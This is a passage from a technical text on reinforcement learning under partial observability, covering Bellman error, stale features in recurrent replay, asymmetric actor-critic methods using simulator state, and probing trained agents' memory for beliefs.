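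Another pair of examples from the book shows that the timing of a chance event can matter. An episode starts in A and moves to either B, which ends with a reward of 1, or C, which ends with 0. If the successor is chosen at random after A, the Bellman error is smallest at the true values, 1 for B and 0 for C. If it is chosen before the episode, which then starts in one of two versions of A that look alike, the Bellman error is smallest at 3/4 and 1/4. Each version of A has only one possible successor, so the jump in value from 1/2 at A to 1 at B counts as an error, and spreading it over two steps reduces the sum of squares. An agent that always waits in the junction task is in a similar position, because its data would look the same if the prize were placed only at the moment it turned.

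The features, weights and learning rule are the same whether the sensor or the encoder merged B and B′, but the difference matters to the engineer. If the encoder merged them, the raw observations for B and B′ may still differ, in which case the engineer can average their targets separately and find the Bellman error of 2/3. If the sensor merged them, no log contains the information needed to separate them.

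An algorithm that minimises the Bellman error from samples needs two independent next steps from the same state, because the formula squares an expectation. A simulator can provide them by restoring the state. Observing the same features twice is not enough, because the process may be in state B the first time and state B′ the second.

In *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, White and White (2021) get around the problem by training a second estimator to predict the expected TD error, which removes the need for a second sample. If this estimator receives only the features, the resulting "identifiable" Bellman error depends only on the data. In the example, it is 0 for both processes at zero weights, because the errors of 1 and −1 cancel when B and B′ look alike. This makes the objective usable, but it no longer measures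 the error in each hidden state. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found that even without hidden states, the Bellman error is a poor proxy for the accuracy of a value function, partly because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel.

### Stored features go out of date

So far we have assumed that the features are fixed. When training changes the encoder, stored observations still correctly record what the environment sent, but stored features are the output of an earlier version of the network.

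This became a practical problem when researchers combined recurrent networks with replay memory, a store of past experience from which an agent such as DQN draws its training examples. A recurrent network needs its memory state as well as the current observation, and a training sequence drawn from the middle of an episode does not show how that memory arose. Kapturowski and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with R2D2, a recurrent version of DQN that collects experience with many copies of the agent at once. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lists the options they considered:

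- start each sequence with an empty memory;
- replay whole episodes;
- store the network's memory state with the sequence and start from that;
- run the network over the first part of the sequence without training on it, a procedure called burn-in, and train on the rest.

Suppose training sequences in the junction task start at the blank junction. If the memory starts empty, the network trains on turns that were based on a sign but has no record of the sign, which is how Q-learning came to value a right turn at 1 in the previous section. Starting from a stored memory avoids this at first, but the memory can become stale as the network changes. For example, suppose a unit outputs +1 after "left" and −1 after "right", and later training reverses the two. The network now treats a stored +1 as "right", so an old record of a successful left turn counts as evidence for turning left after a sign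 that read "right". Burn-in that begins in the corridor solves the problem, because the current network processes the sign again and computes a new memory of it.

Burn-in can recover only what happened during the burn-in period. If the sign appeared 60 steps earlier and burn-in covers 40, only the stored state contains any trace of it, and that trace may be in an outdated encoding. R2D2 therefore combines stored states with burn-in. According to *Reinforcement learning with world model*, stored states were much more effective than burn-in alone at reducing the resulting errors in Q-values, and improved performance more consistently. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, presents burn-in as the remedy for the staleness of stored states.

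Later work has mostly adjusted this compromise. PPO trains on recent experience, but its stored memory states still become slightly outdated after the first update. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a version that can recompute these states before each pass over the data. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses shorter training sequences and a much longer burn-in than R2D2, and reports good results with a single copy of the agent collecting data. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still lists drift between the networks that collect experience and the one that learns from it as an issue in such systems.

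The RISE method in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) instead passes each image through a frozen network, pretrained to classify photographs, and stores the output in replay memory. During training, a recurrent network reprocesses up to 160 of these stored encodings, while a separate, trainable encoder handles the current image. The stored encodings do not become outdated, because the network that produced them never changes. In effect, this restores the conditions under which features count as observations, but the frozen network cannot learn to keep the information the task requires.

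A strong agent for Atari games scored 22.9 percent higher with RISE than with an ordinary recurrent network, and took 84 percent less time. The comparison is not quite equal, because the ordinary network received only 20 past images to keep its running time manageable. Memory also helped more in some environments than in others, and in some it did not help at all.

Clark and colleagues also tried storing encodings from the agent's own changing encoder, and this reduced performance only slightly. Staleness may therefore matter less than the reversed code in the junction example suggests, perhaps because encoders usually change gradually. But each stored encoding covered a single image, and the recurrent network still recomputed its memory from these encodings each time, so the result does not show that stale recurrent states are harmless.

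### Where the agent ends

The line between observation and feature may still seem arbitrary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines the consequences of this objection for the theory. Programs that play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to their network. We can count this step as part of the environment or the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal value function generally differs because its inputs differ.

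His smallest example is a one-step problem with two equally likely situations and a single action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The only value estimate available to the learner is 0.5 in both. If we draw the boundary so that the learner cannot tell the situations apart, there is one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. The data and the algorithm have not changed. Yet a standard guarantee gives different answers. It bounds the learned policy's expected reward from below by

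v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best expected reward, here 0.5. C is 1 because there is only one action, ε is the remaining training error, here 0, and ε_approx is the smallest mean squared distance between an available estimate and the true values. With one situation, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With two, ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to −0.5, although an agent with only one action cannot choose badly.

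Jiang therefore looks for conditions that do not depend on the boundary. The usual assumption is that the learner's set of candidate functions contains the true value function, which must be correct in every state. In one-step problems, he asks instead for a candidate f* with two properties:

E_ν[f*] = E_ν[R]

L(f) − L(f*) = E_μ[(f − f*)²] for every candidate f

Here ν is any distribution of situations and actions that the candidates' greedy policies can produce, μ is the distribution of the training data, and L is the mean squared error in predicting reward. The first property requires f* to be right on average for each greedy policy, but not necessarily in each situation. The second ensures that least-squares fitting leads to f*. The constant estimate of 0.5 has both properties wherever we draw the boundary, and the guarantee becomes 0.5 in both versions.

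Jiang analyses fitted Q-iteration for problems with many steps. The method repeatedly fits a candidate value function to the reward plus the discounted maximum of the previous fit. Analyses usually assume that the candidates include the exact result of every such update, but Jiang requires only a candidate that is right on average and that least squares can find. His guarantee compares the learned policy with the greedy policy for a particular candidate, because even which policy is optimal depends on the boundary. An engineer could in principle check these averages from data, whereas ordinary data cannot establish that the candidates include the true value function. Jiang concedes that checking every candidate and every distribution would be very demanding, and he does not recommend abandoning the usual analyses.

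A policy's expected return from the start of an episode does not depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In the junction task it is 0.5 under the reference policy. If we count the agent's memory as part of the environment, the junction has three observable situations, worth 1, 1 and 0. If we count the memory as part of the agent and condition only on the blank, the junction has one observable situation, worth 0.5.

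From this point of view, the Bellman error cannot be learned from the data because it depends on the boundary, while the data are the same wherever the boundary is drawn. Jiang adds that restoring a simulator's state does not solve this problem, because what counts as restoring the state also depends on the boundary. Copying the whole memory of a game emulator also copies its random-number generator, so the same action always leads to the same next step. Replaying the agent's observations and actions instead may produce a different hidden state. Demonstrations have a similar problem. An expert that sees where the prize is has no reason to look at the sign, so an agent that imitates it never learns to look.

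Jiang makes the whole argument in terms of MDPs. He notes that the intermediate boundaries create partially observable environments, but that one can treat these as MDPs over histories, and he concludes that partial observability has little to do with his concern. That seems right for the guarantees he studies. But the choice of boundary still matters to a designer, who needs to know whether to replace a sensor or retrain an encoder.

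He also assumes that the learner's set of functions stays fixed while we move the boundary. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a frozen encoder like the one in RISE can reasonably be counted as part of it. An encoder that is still learning cannot, because the same state would then produce different observations each time the agent updated the encoder's parameters.

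## Critics that see the hidden state

After actor-critic training, the agent needs only the actor, which is its policy, and not the critic, which estimated the policy's value. The critic can therefore use information that the agent will never have, such as the full environment state from a simulator. In asymmetric actor-critic training, the critic receives this state while the policy receives only observations or the history.

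Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method for robot manipulation in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). At each step, their simulator rendered a camera image for the policy and passed its full state to the critic. They report that this significantly improved performance and let them transfer more complex behaviour to real robots. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) credits such critics with a part in several later successes, including the control of fusion plasma and champion-level drone racing.

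The critic matters because it determines how training changes the policy. With θ for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the expected return J is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ q_π(H(t), A(t)) ∇ log π(A(t) | H(t)) ]

where q_π(h, a) is the expected return after action a at history h. Actions with a higher q become more likely. Most methods replace q with the TD error, which they calculate from the critic v̂:

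δ(t) = R(t+1) + γ v̂(next input) − v̂(current input)

The last term is a baseline that does not depend on the action, so it affects only the noise in the gradient. The middle term estimates the rewards after the next one, and an error in it can push the gradient toward the wrong action.

### State values when the policy has memory

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, examine what happens when the critic estimates v_π(s) although the policy acts on the history. Their first result is that v_π(s) is generally not well defined. To calculate it, one needs the probability of each action in state s:

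Pr(a | s) = Σ_h Pr(h | s) π(a | h)

The sum runs over histories of every length. At a given time step t, the probability of a history given the state has a clear meaning, but it changes with t, and the state does not include the time. In the Heaven/Hell problem, an agent can be at the fork early in an episode and again later, with the environment in the same state both times. Early on, it is probably on its way to find out which exit is good. Later, it is probably on its way back and knows which way to turn.

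Baisero and Amato conclude that the critic's target will keep shifting, so training cannot converge. That seems too strong for a fixed policy. If the weighting of time steps is also fixed, for example by how often training samples each one, the average return from a state is well defined, though it depends on that weighting as well as on the environment and the policy.

Even a well-defined state value is generally biased. To replace the history value without bias, it would have to satisfy

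v_π(h) = Σ_s b(s) v_π(s)

for every history, where b is the belief after h. Baisero and Amato's proof considers two histories that lead to the same belief but to different behaviour. The right-hand side is the same for both, while the true values generally differ. The broken sign from earlier is such a case, because a policy that follows it is worth 0.8 after "left" and −0.8 after "right". Wherever the prize is, this policy finds it half the time, so both state values are 0 and so is their average.

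A reactive policy removes the first problem if the observation depends only on the current state, because each action then has the same probability in a given state at every time step. Another of Baisero and Amato's examples shows that the bias remains. The environment is permanently in a good or a bad state, with equal probability. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the action "good", and its policy is to copy the latest observation.

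At a discount rate of 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the bad one 5. After a first observation of "good", the agent's belief in the good state is 2/3, so the average of the state values, weighted by belief, is 8.33. The true value given that observation is 8.5. The average is too low because the value of the bad state allows for the possibility that the state has just produced the observation "bad", which the agent already knows didn't happen.

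The state value is well defined and unbiased if the policy is reactive and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. The observation then contains the same information as the state in another form. Baisero and Amato argue that this was the case in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, whose camera images showed nearly the whole workspace without obstructions. A state critic is useful there because it can learn values without first learning to interpret images.

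### A critic with both inputs

The remedy is to give the critic the history as well as the state:

v_π(h, s) = E_π[G(t) | H(t) = h, S(t) = s]

The joint value of a history and a state, v_π(h, s), is well defined for every policy because the history determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the environment will respond. Its average over the belief equals v_π(h). The same holds for action values. Replacing q_π(h, a) with q_π(h, s, a) does not change the expected gradient, because the gradient formula is linear in q and the agent's action does not depend on the state once the history is given.

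In the junction task, each environment state occurs at only one time step, so the state value is well defined and the only problem is the bias. Under the reference policy, the agent always finds a prize on the left, but it finds a prize on the right only if it looked, not if it waited. The state critic's values at the junction are therefore 1 for "prize left" and 0 for "prize right".

| History at the junction | True value | State critic, averaged over the belief | Joint critic | Joint critic, averaged |
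|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked, sign read "left" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| looked, sign read "right" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| waited, no sign | 0 | 0.5 | +1 if left, −1 if right | 0 |

The state critic rates having waited above having seen "right", when it should rate it lower. Baisero and Amato note that a separate state value for each time step would always be well defined, but that nobody had proved whether it is unbiased. The values in this table all belong to a single time step, so they show that it can be biased.

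The consequences for training arise at the start, where the agent chooses between looking and waiting. The state critic assigns both the start and the corridor a value of 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The joint critic assigns the start the same values, because the history there contains no choice yet, but its corridor values depend on whether the agent looked.

| First action | Prize | TD error, state critic | TD error, joint critic | TD error, history critic |
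|---|---|---|---|---|
| look | left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| look | right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| wait | left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| wait | right | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

With the joint critic, the TD error averages 0.5 for looking and −0.5 for waiting, which is correct. With the state critic it is always 0, so the agent has no reason to look. Looking changes what the agent knows without changing the environment state, and a value that depends only on that state cannot register the difference. (QMDP also gives looking no credit, but it assumes that the agent will soon see everything.)

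The bias comes entirely from using the state critic's value in place of later rewards. Using that value as a baseline adds no bias, even if the value is wrong, because the agent's action doesn't depend on the state once the history is given. A method can therefore reduce the bias by relying more on actual rewards. If it adds the later TD errors with weights λ and λ², the state critic's estimate of the advantage of looking over waiting rises from 0 to λ², compared with a true advantage of 1.

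Some training objectives are not linear in the critic's values. One example from Lambrechts is advantage-weighted regression, which weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the average under the policy. Suppose an agent has waited and tosses a coin at the junction. Given the prize's side, each turn has an advantage of +1 or −1, so its average weight is (e + 1/e) / 2, or about 1.54. Given only the history, the advantage is 0 and the weight is 1. Using the state therefore favours an action whose result depends on the hidden state over a safe action with the same average result. Lambrechts nevertheless sees the difference as a further reason to use asymmetric critics with such objectives.

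### The Heaven-Hell experiments

Baisero and Amato compared five agents on eight navigation tasks. Three had recurrent policies and differed only in whether the critic received the history, the state or both. The other two received only the last two or four actions and observations and generally did poorly, which confirmed that most of the tasks require a longer memory. Baisero and Amato tried 45 combinations of training settings for each agent and task, with 20 runs per combination (about 36,000 runs in all), and compared the agents at their best settings.

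In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the good exit gives +1 and the bad one −1, and a priest at a third dead end reveals which is which. In the Shopping tasks, the agent has to query an item's position, remember it and go there to buy the item. Car-Flag places a car on a line between a good and a bad flag, and a third flag shows which is which. In Cleaner, two robots have to cover a maze. In Memory-Four-Rooms, the colour of a beacon identifies the right exit.

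| Tasks | History critic | State critic | Joint critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | fails | fails | solves both |
| Shopping (two sizes) | learns | slow, settles on a worse policy | better or faster than both others |
| Car-Flag | fails | does well | matches the state critic |
| Cleaner | does well | learns, then collapses | matches the history critic |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | does well | fails | matches the history critic |

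The Car-Flag result is surprising because the task is structured like Heaven-Hell. Baisero and Amato mention the position of the informative flag as one significant difference. The car may often pass this flag without a deliberate detour, in which case the state critic's inability to reward a search for information would matter less.

They also tracked the critics' values at the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task for four combinations: heaven on the left or right, and the priest visited or not. Before a visit to the priest, the history critic had to give the same value for both positions of heaven. The state critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. Only the joint critic could distinguish all four combinations, and it learned to give higher values after a visit. But each critic evaluated its own agent's policy, and only the agent with the joint critic had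 learned to use the priest's answer. The gap in the joint critic's values is therefore partly a result of successful learning, and may also have contributed to it.

### Why the state helps

A joint critic's advantage over a state critic is easy to explain, but its advantage over a history critic is harder to account for. The policy gradient depends only on history values, and the joint critic's values average to exactly those.

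Baisero and Amato give two reasons for rejecting the explanation they call "state as information", in which the state gives the critic information that the history lacks. First, history values already contain everything the gradient requires, so no other values can be more informative for computing it. Second, a state drawn at random from the belief would give an estimate of the history value with the same mean and variance as the true state does.

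They propose instead that the state acts as a feature of the history. It is difficult for a recurrent critic to learn a useful summary of a long sequence. The belief would be an excellent summary, and the true state is effectively a random sample from it. On this view, the state gives the critic a hint about what the history implies, and another sample from the belief would presumably work as well.

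The argument about resampled states is correct for the value estimate alone, but training compares that estimate with the actual return. If an agent waited and turned left, its return is +1 or −1, depending on which side the prize is on.

- With the true state, the joint critic's baseline always equals the return, so the difference between them is always 0.
- With the history alone, the baseline is 0 and the difference has a variance of 1.
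- With a resampled state, the baseline is +1 or −1 independently of the return, and the difference has a variance of 2.

The true state removes noise that a resampled state would add. The critic also has to be trained on true states. Resampled states carry no information about the return beyond the history, so a critic trained on them would learn to ignore them.

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, make a related argument about variance. On average, the return varies less given the history and some fact about the state than given the history alone, so the critic's training targets can be less noisy. In a table with one entry per history, the entry for "waited" averages returns of +1 and −1, and after 100 episodes it is typically still off by about 0.1. In a table with a separate entry for each side the prize can be on, each entry is exact after one visit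 if it simply averages the returns. Neither table has to learn a summary of the history, so the feature explanation does not account for this benefit. Some of the noise reappears when the method uses these values to judge earlier actions, so the TD errors for the first action vary.

Ebi and colleagues also prove that, instead of the full state, the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, alongside the history, without changing the expected gradient. In the junction task, the prize's side would be enough. The signal could also be the action of an expert who sees the state. The critic can safely use that action as an input, although the agent should not imitate it. In their experiments, carefully chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. They suggest choosing signals before training by testing for statistical dependence, or after training by measuring how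 much each signal improves the prediction of values.

In *Role of State in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero (2025) takes a more open position than before and considers four possible explanations for why giving the critic the state helps training, which may all be true to some degree. The first two are that the state provides information and that it serves as a feature. The third is that the state adds noise to the gradient where the agent is uncertain, and that this noise helps training escape poor policies. The fourth is that features of the state are easier to learn than features of the history, so the critic would improve early in training, which would lead to better policies and better data. If the benefit comes from information, it should be largest when the history leaves the state uncertain, but if the state serves as a feature, the benefit should be largest when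 the history almost determines the state.

The proposed tests are meant to separate these effects. One uses a table instead of a network, which rules out any benefit from generalising across histories. Another replaces the true state with a sample from the belief, and a third adds noise of matching variance to an ordinary history critic. The poster *Role of State in Partially Observable RL* (Baisero) describes preliminary Heaven-Hell runs with five random seeds, including some where the critic receives only heaven's side or only the agent's position. It describes the reason for the benefit as poorly understood.

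### What the 2025 bounds explain

Real agents do not keep their full history, so their critics do not receive it. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore compare a critic that receives the agent state z with one that receives both z and the environment state s. A fixed rule updates the agent state, and both critics are linear functions of fixed features.

The pair (s, z) of environment state and agent state has the Markov property. The agent state determines the probabilities of the next action, and the environment state and that action determine the probabilities of what happens next in the environment. All three determine the probabilities of the next agent state. The values of (s, z) therefore satisfy a Bellman equation, so TD learning uses the correct target. The values of z alone generally do not satisfy such an equation, because of the aliasing discussed earlier.

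Lambrechts and colleagues bound the average error of each critic after K updates, when each target uses m real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

- **Critic with s and z:** error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift
- **Critic with z only:** error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The first term comes from learning with limited data and shrinks as K^(−1/4). The second reflects how well a linear function can fit the true values, and the third arises because the situations m steps later have a different distribution from those that the method updates. The aliasing term is

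ε_alias = 2 / (1 − γ) × ‖ E[ Σ γ^(km) d(b̂(km), b(km)) | Z(0) ] ‖

b is the belief given the history, b̂ is the belief given only the agent state, and d is the total variation distance between them. The sum is over k = 0, 1, 2, ..., and the outer bars denote a root mean square over the starting situations. If an agent in the junction task always looks but keeps only the latest observation, the two beliefs are equal until the junction, where b assigns probability 1 to one side and b̂ assigns 1/2 to each, so the distance is 1/2.

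A second bound limits how far the best policy found during training falls short of the best policy that uses the same agent state. For the ordinary critic, this bound includes an inference term, which is the discounted sum of the same distances under the best policy. For the critic that receives s, the bound has neither this term nor the aliasing term in the critic's error.

The asymmetric critic removes those errors but can add another when the algorithm updates the policy. The update fits the critic's advantages with a linear function of features that depend only on the agent state and the action. The asymmetric critic's advantages also depend on the hidden state s, which these features cannot represent. Suppose again that an agent has waited and tosses a coin to decide which way to turn. The advantage of a left turn is +1 or −1, depending on where the prize is, so the best fit is 0 and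 is off by 1 either way. The ordinary critic's advantage is 0, which the features fit exactly. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that this residual error may be higher for the asymmetric critic, even when the critic itself is a table.

The bounds do not prove that asymmetric training is always better, because they are upper limits and the terms that vanish may be smaller than the increase in the residual. They also compare the learned policy only with policies that use the same agent state. If the agent forgets the sign in the junction task, the best such policy still earns 0, whatever the critic receives. The proof also assumes that every policy during training has a sufficient chance of reaching the situations and actions that the best policy visits.

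The bounds help clarify the dispute over why giving the critic the environment state helps. If the agent state contained the full history, b̂ would equal b and both aliasing terms would be zero for either critic. This agrees with Baisero and Amato's claim that the full history already provides the information needed for the gradient. When the agent state is lossy, the environment state gives the critic information it would otherwise lack. Lambrechts and colleagues expect this to matter in recurrent networks too, particularly early in training, before the network has learned what to remember, but their proof does not cover networks that learn their own memory.

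### Reusing the policy's memory

A joint critic usually summarises the history with its own recurrent network, separate from the policy's. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second network is unnecessary. Its critic receives the environment state and the policy's memory z. Only the policy gradient, not the critic's error, trains the network that produces z.

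For an environment state s and agent memory z, v_π(s, z) provably equals v_π(s, h) for every history h that leads to z. This holds even if the memory has discarded most of the history, because forgotten information can no longer affect the agent's actions. For example, if an agent in the junction task forgets the sign and always turns left, its value at the junction is +1 when the prize is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. To predict this, the critic needs the environment state, because the same memory can occur with the prize on either side, but it doesn't need a record of the sign.

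Louette and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated chase between two small drones. The pursuer has ten seconds to come within 20 cm of an evader, which follows one of four preset behaviours. The chase takes place in either an open arena or one containing a wall with a gap. The pursuer's policy receives a 64 × 64 pixel camera image and its own previous action. The critic also receives 64 numbers that describe both drones and identify the evader's behaviour. They trained the policy with PPO and compared four critics, using 20 random seeds for each critic in each arena and 51.2 million steps per run.

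| Critic's input | Open arena | Arena with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| state and policy's memory | among the best | slightly best, with the highest capture rate |
| state and separate summary of the history | lower return, varies more between seeds | learns more slowly |
| state only | about equal to the memory-state critic | slightly lower return |
| state, current observation and previous action | fails | fails |

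In both arenas, the memory-state critic reached a return at least as high as the final return of the critic with a separate summary, and did so in fewer steps. Louette and colleagues attribute this to their critic not having to learn a summary of its own. However, they used the same training settings for all four critics, so tuning each one separately might narrow the gap.

The advantage over the state-only critic was small even with the wall. Louette and colleagues suggest that the state-only critic has little bias when the evader is usually visible. The training method may also have kept the advantage small. With λ = 0.95, it relied on real rewards over roughly 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, whereas Baisero and Amato's agents used one-step TD errors. In all the runs where the pursuer learned to chase, it still hit the wall in about 35 to 40 percent of episodes in the second arena.

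The failure of the fourth critic is harder to interpret. Louette and colleagues take it as evidence that the memory is essential, because the current observation and previous action are much less informative about the return than the history is. But the state-only critic had even less information and learned well, so it seems more likely that the fourth critic failed because it was difficult to train on the additional inputs.

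The proof covers any recurrent policy with a deterministic memory update, but the experiments cover only this task in two arenas. Louette and colleagues propose testing on standard partially observable benchmarks next. They also leave open the case where the evader learns and has its own memory, because its behaviour would then depend on information missing from the critic's input.

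## Interpreting the features of a trained agent

A simulator that gives the environment state to a critic during training can also give it to a researcher afterwards. The researcher then knows where the prize is at every step and can test whether the trained agent's features carry this information. If they do, saying that the agent "knows" which side the prize is on can mean three different things, and each needs its own check.

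| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The variable is readable from the features. | Train a probe on the features and test it on new episodes. |
| The information comes from memory. | Train the same probe on the current observation alone and compare. |
| The policy or the value estimate uses it. | Change the features and see whether the output changes. |

A variable may be readable from an agent's features only because the current observation contains it, and an agent may remember something that has no effect on its actions.

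To train a probe, the researcher freezes the agent's parameters and records the features over many episodes, together with the true value of the variable. The probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that learns to predict the variable from the features. It should be small because a large network might compute something that the agent never did, such as the distance to a wall in a camera image.

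### What a probe can read at the junction

Suppose an agent follows the reference policy, remembers the sign and stands at the blank junction. How accurately a probe can predict the prize's side depends on the probe's input.

| Input to the probe | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| current observation | 50% |
| whole history | 75% |
| environment state | 100% |

A probe given the history is always right if the agent looked and right half the time if it waited, so its accuracy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75 percent. The agent's features cannot contain more evidence than the history, so 75 percent is also the limit for a probe on those features. A researcher who expected 100 percent might think that the agent's memory was faulty when it was perfect. The limit depends on the policy, and is (1 + p)/2 if the agent looks with probability p.

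A probe score above 75 percent on the test data suggests a leak. The researcher may have recorded the features after the reward arrived, or the policy network may be receiving part of the simulator's state by mistake, which can easily happen when the critic is meant to receive it. In longer tasks, the test data may include steps from the same episodes as the training data. Because the prize stays in one place throughout an episode, a flexible probe can learn to identify the episode and output the location it was trained on. Small samples can also produce a high score by luck. With 100 test episodes, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, so a score of 80 percent would not be surprising. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so the same score would be surprising.

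A probe can reach the same accuracy on features with quite different contents. Log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the true side, distinguishes such features better. Its lowest possible value is the 1 bit of entropy in the prize's side minus the information the features carry about that side.

| What the features contain | Best accuracy | Lowest log loss (bits) |
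|---|---|---|
| "left", "right" or "none" | 75% | 0.50 |
| whether or not a sign read "left" | 75% | 0.69 |
| the turn the agent is about to make | 75% | 0.69 |
| the sign's side, or a coin toss if there was no sign | 75% | 0.81 |
| whether it looked | 50% | 1.00 |

The row for the planned turn matters because the last layers of any policy network contain the action the agent is about to take, and a probe for the prize's side may be detecting only that action. To rule this out, the researcher can use only episodes in which the agent turns left and test whether the probe still distinguishes episodes with a "left" sign from those with no sign.

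At the blank junction, a probe on the current observation scores 50 percent, so any reliable score above that must come from memory. In tasks with camera images, a small probe may fail on raw pixels and succeed on the network's features even though the variable is visible in the current image, so this difference alone doesn't show that the agent used memory. A better baseline is the network's encoding of the current image before it is combined with memory, or the features the network produces with its memory cleared.

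### Changing the features

The simplest intervention copies the memory from one episode into another. In both episodes the agent stands at the same blank junction, so the current observations are identical and only the memory differs. If the agent and its value estimate work perfectly, the results under the reference policy are as follows.

| Memory before and after | Turn | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
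| "left" to "right" | changes from left to right | stays at 1 |
| "left" to "none" | stays left | falls from 1 to 0 |
| "right" to "none" | changes from right to left | falls from 1 to 0 |

The value estimate depends on whether there was a sign, and the turn depends on whether the sign read "right". A researcher who changed "left" to "right" and watched only the value estimate would therefore see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the network ignores its memory.

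Copying the whole memory shows that something in it matters, but not what. Testing a single variable is harder because it requires changing only the features that encode that variable. If two units both store the sign but the policy uses only one, the probe may rely on the other, and changing that unit will have no effect. A partial change can also produce a combination that never occurs naturally, with one unit indicating "left" and the other "right". The agent may then behave differently only because the combination is unfamiliar. It helps to compare the effect of the change with that of random changes of the same size, and to predict the new action beforehand. If the agent turns right after an edit towards "right", that is better evidence than if it merely does something different.

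### Equal values and shared features

Suppose a critic has its own network, trained only to estimate the reference policy's value. At the junction, that value is 1 after either sign and 0 after waiting, so a single unit that records whether the agent looked is enough to estimate it. Such a network has the same features for both signs, so a probe for the prize's side would score 50 percent even though the value estimates are exactly right.

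The same result would be a defect in the policy's network, because the agent needs to know which way to turn. A failed probe can therefore indicate a defect only if the situations it could not tell apart differ in what the network has to output, whether that is the value or the best action.

The probe may also be too simple. If two units have the same sign when the prize is on the left and opposite signs when it is on the right, a probe that takes a weighted sum of the two cannot separate the sides, but a slightly larger probe can.

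### Beliefs in recurrent networks

A trained memory might well contain the belief state, since the belief state is enough for choosing the best action. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks by Q-learning and estimated the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief. One environment, the T-Maze, resembles a longer junction task. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from a crossroads, and the agent must remember this while walking along a corridor of 50 or 100 cells. The study compared five types of recurrent network, with four training runs each.

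In the 50-cell maze, the networks' information about the belief rose with the return during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the highest return. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60 in the longer maze, in a version of the maze with random movements, and in two tasks set on a mountain.

In the short maze, the memory can contain at most log₂ 102, or about 6.67, bits of information about the belief, because the maze has 102 states before the episode ends, the best policy visits them equally often, and the history always determines the state. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits.

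This total is a poor measure of whether a network remembers the treasure's side. There are 51 positions and two possible sides, so position accounts for log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, and the side for only 1. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the first observation would score well above 5 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time. A separate probe for the side would show whether the network remembers it.

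The networks probably track their position so closely because they learn values, and an accurate value estimate depends on the distance to the crossroads. The treasure is worth 4 and the discount rate is 0.98, so the best return is 4 at the crossroads but only 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.5, at the start. The best policy is to keep walking until the crossroads and then turn, which doesn't require knowing the distance. Lambrechts and colleagues also make the general point that value estimates usually require a richer summary of the history than the best policy does.

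They also added up to four variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the information in the agent's memory about the relevant variables rose and the information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the policy was optimal. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because those variables had much more entropy. The trend over training is therefore more informative than a comparison of raw bits.

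All of this evidence is correlational. A common factor may improve both a network's memory and its return during training. Lambrechts and colleagues propose training networks directly to encode more information about the belief, which would also test whether encoding more leads to higher returns.

### What an untrained network already contains

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that only predict reward and choose no actions. The main task comes from experiments with mice. A reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except in 10 percent of trials, when no reward comes. Every 0.2 seconds, the network receives one of three observations: odour, reward or nothing.

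Right after the odour, the probability that a reward is on its way is 0.9. If half of the possible reward times, weighted by probability, have passed without one, it has dropped to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82

and after 2.8 seconds it is 0. Because timing matters, the full belief has 25 numbers, each the probability of being at a certain point in the trial or in the wait between trials.

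Hennig and colleagues used TD learning to train 12 networks of 50 units each. The networks were trained only to predict future reward, but a weighted sum of their units' activations explained 67 percent of the variance in the beliefs. The researchers also trained probes to identify the true hidden state. For the trained networks, the probes' log-likelihood came close to that of the exact belief, which served as a ceiling much like the 75 percent ceiling at the junction.

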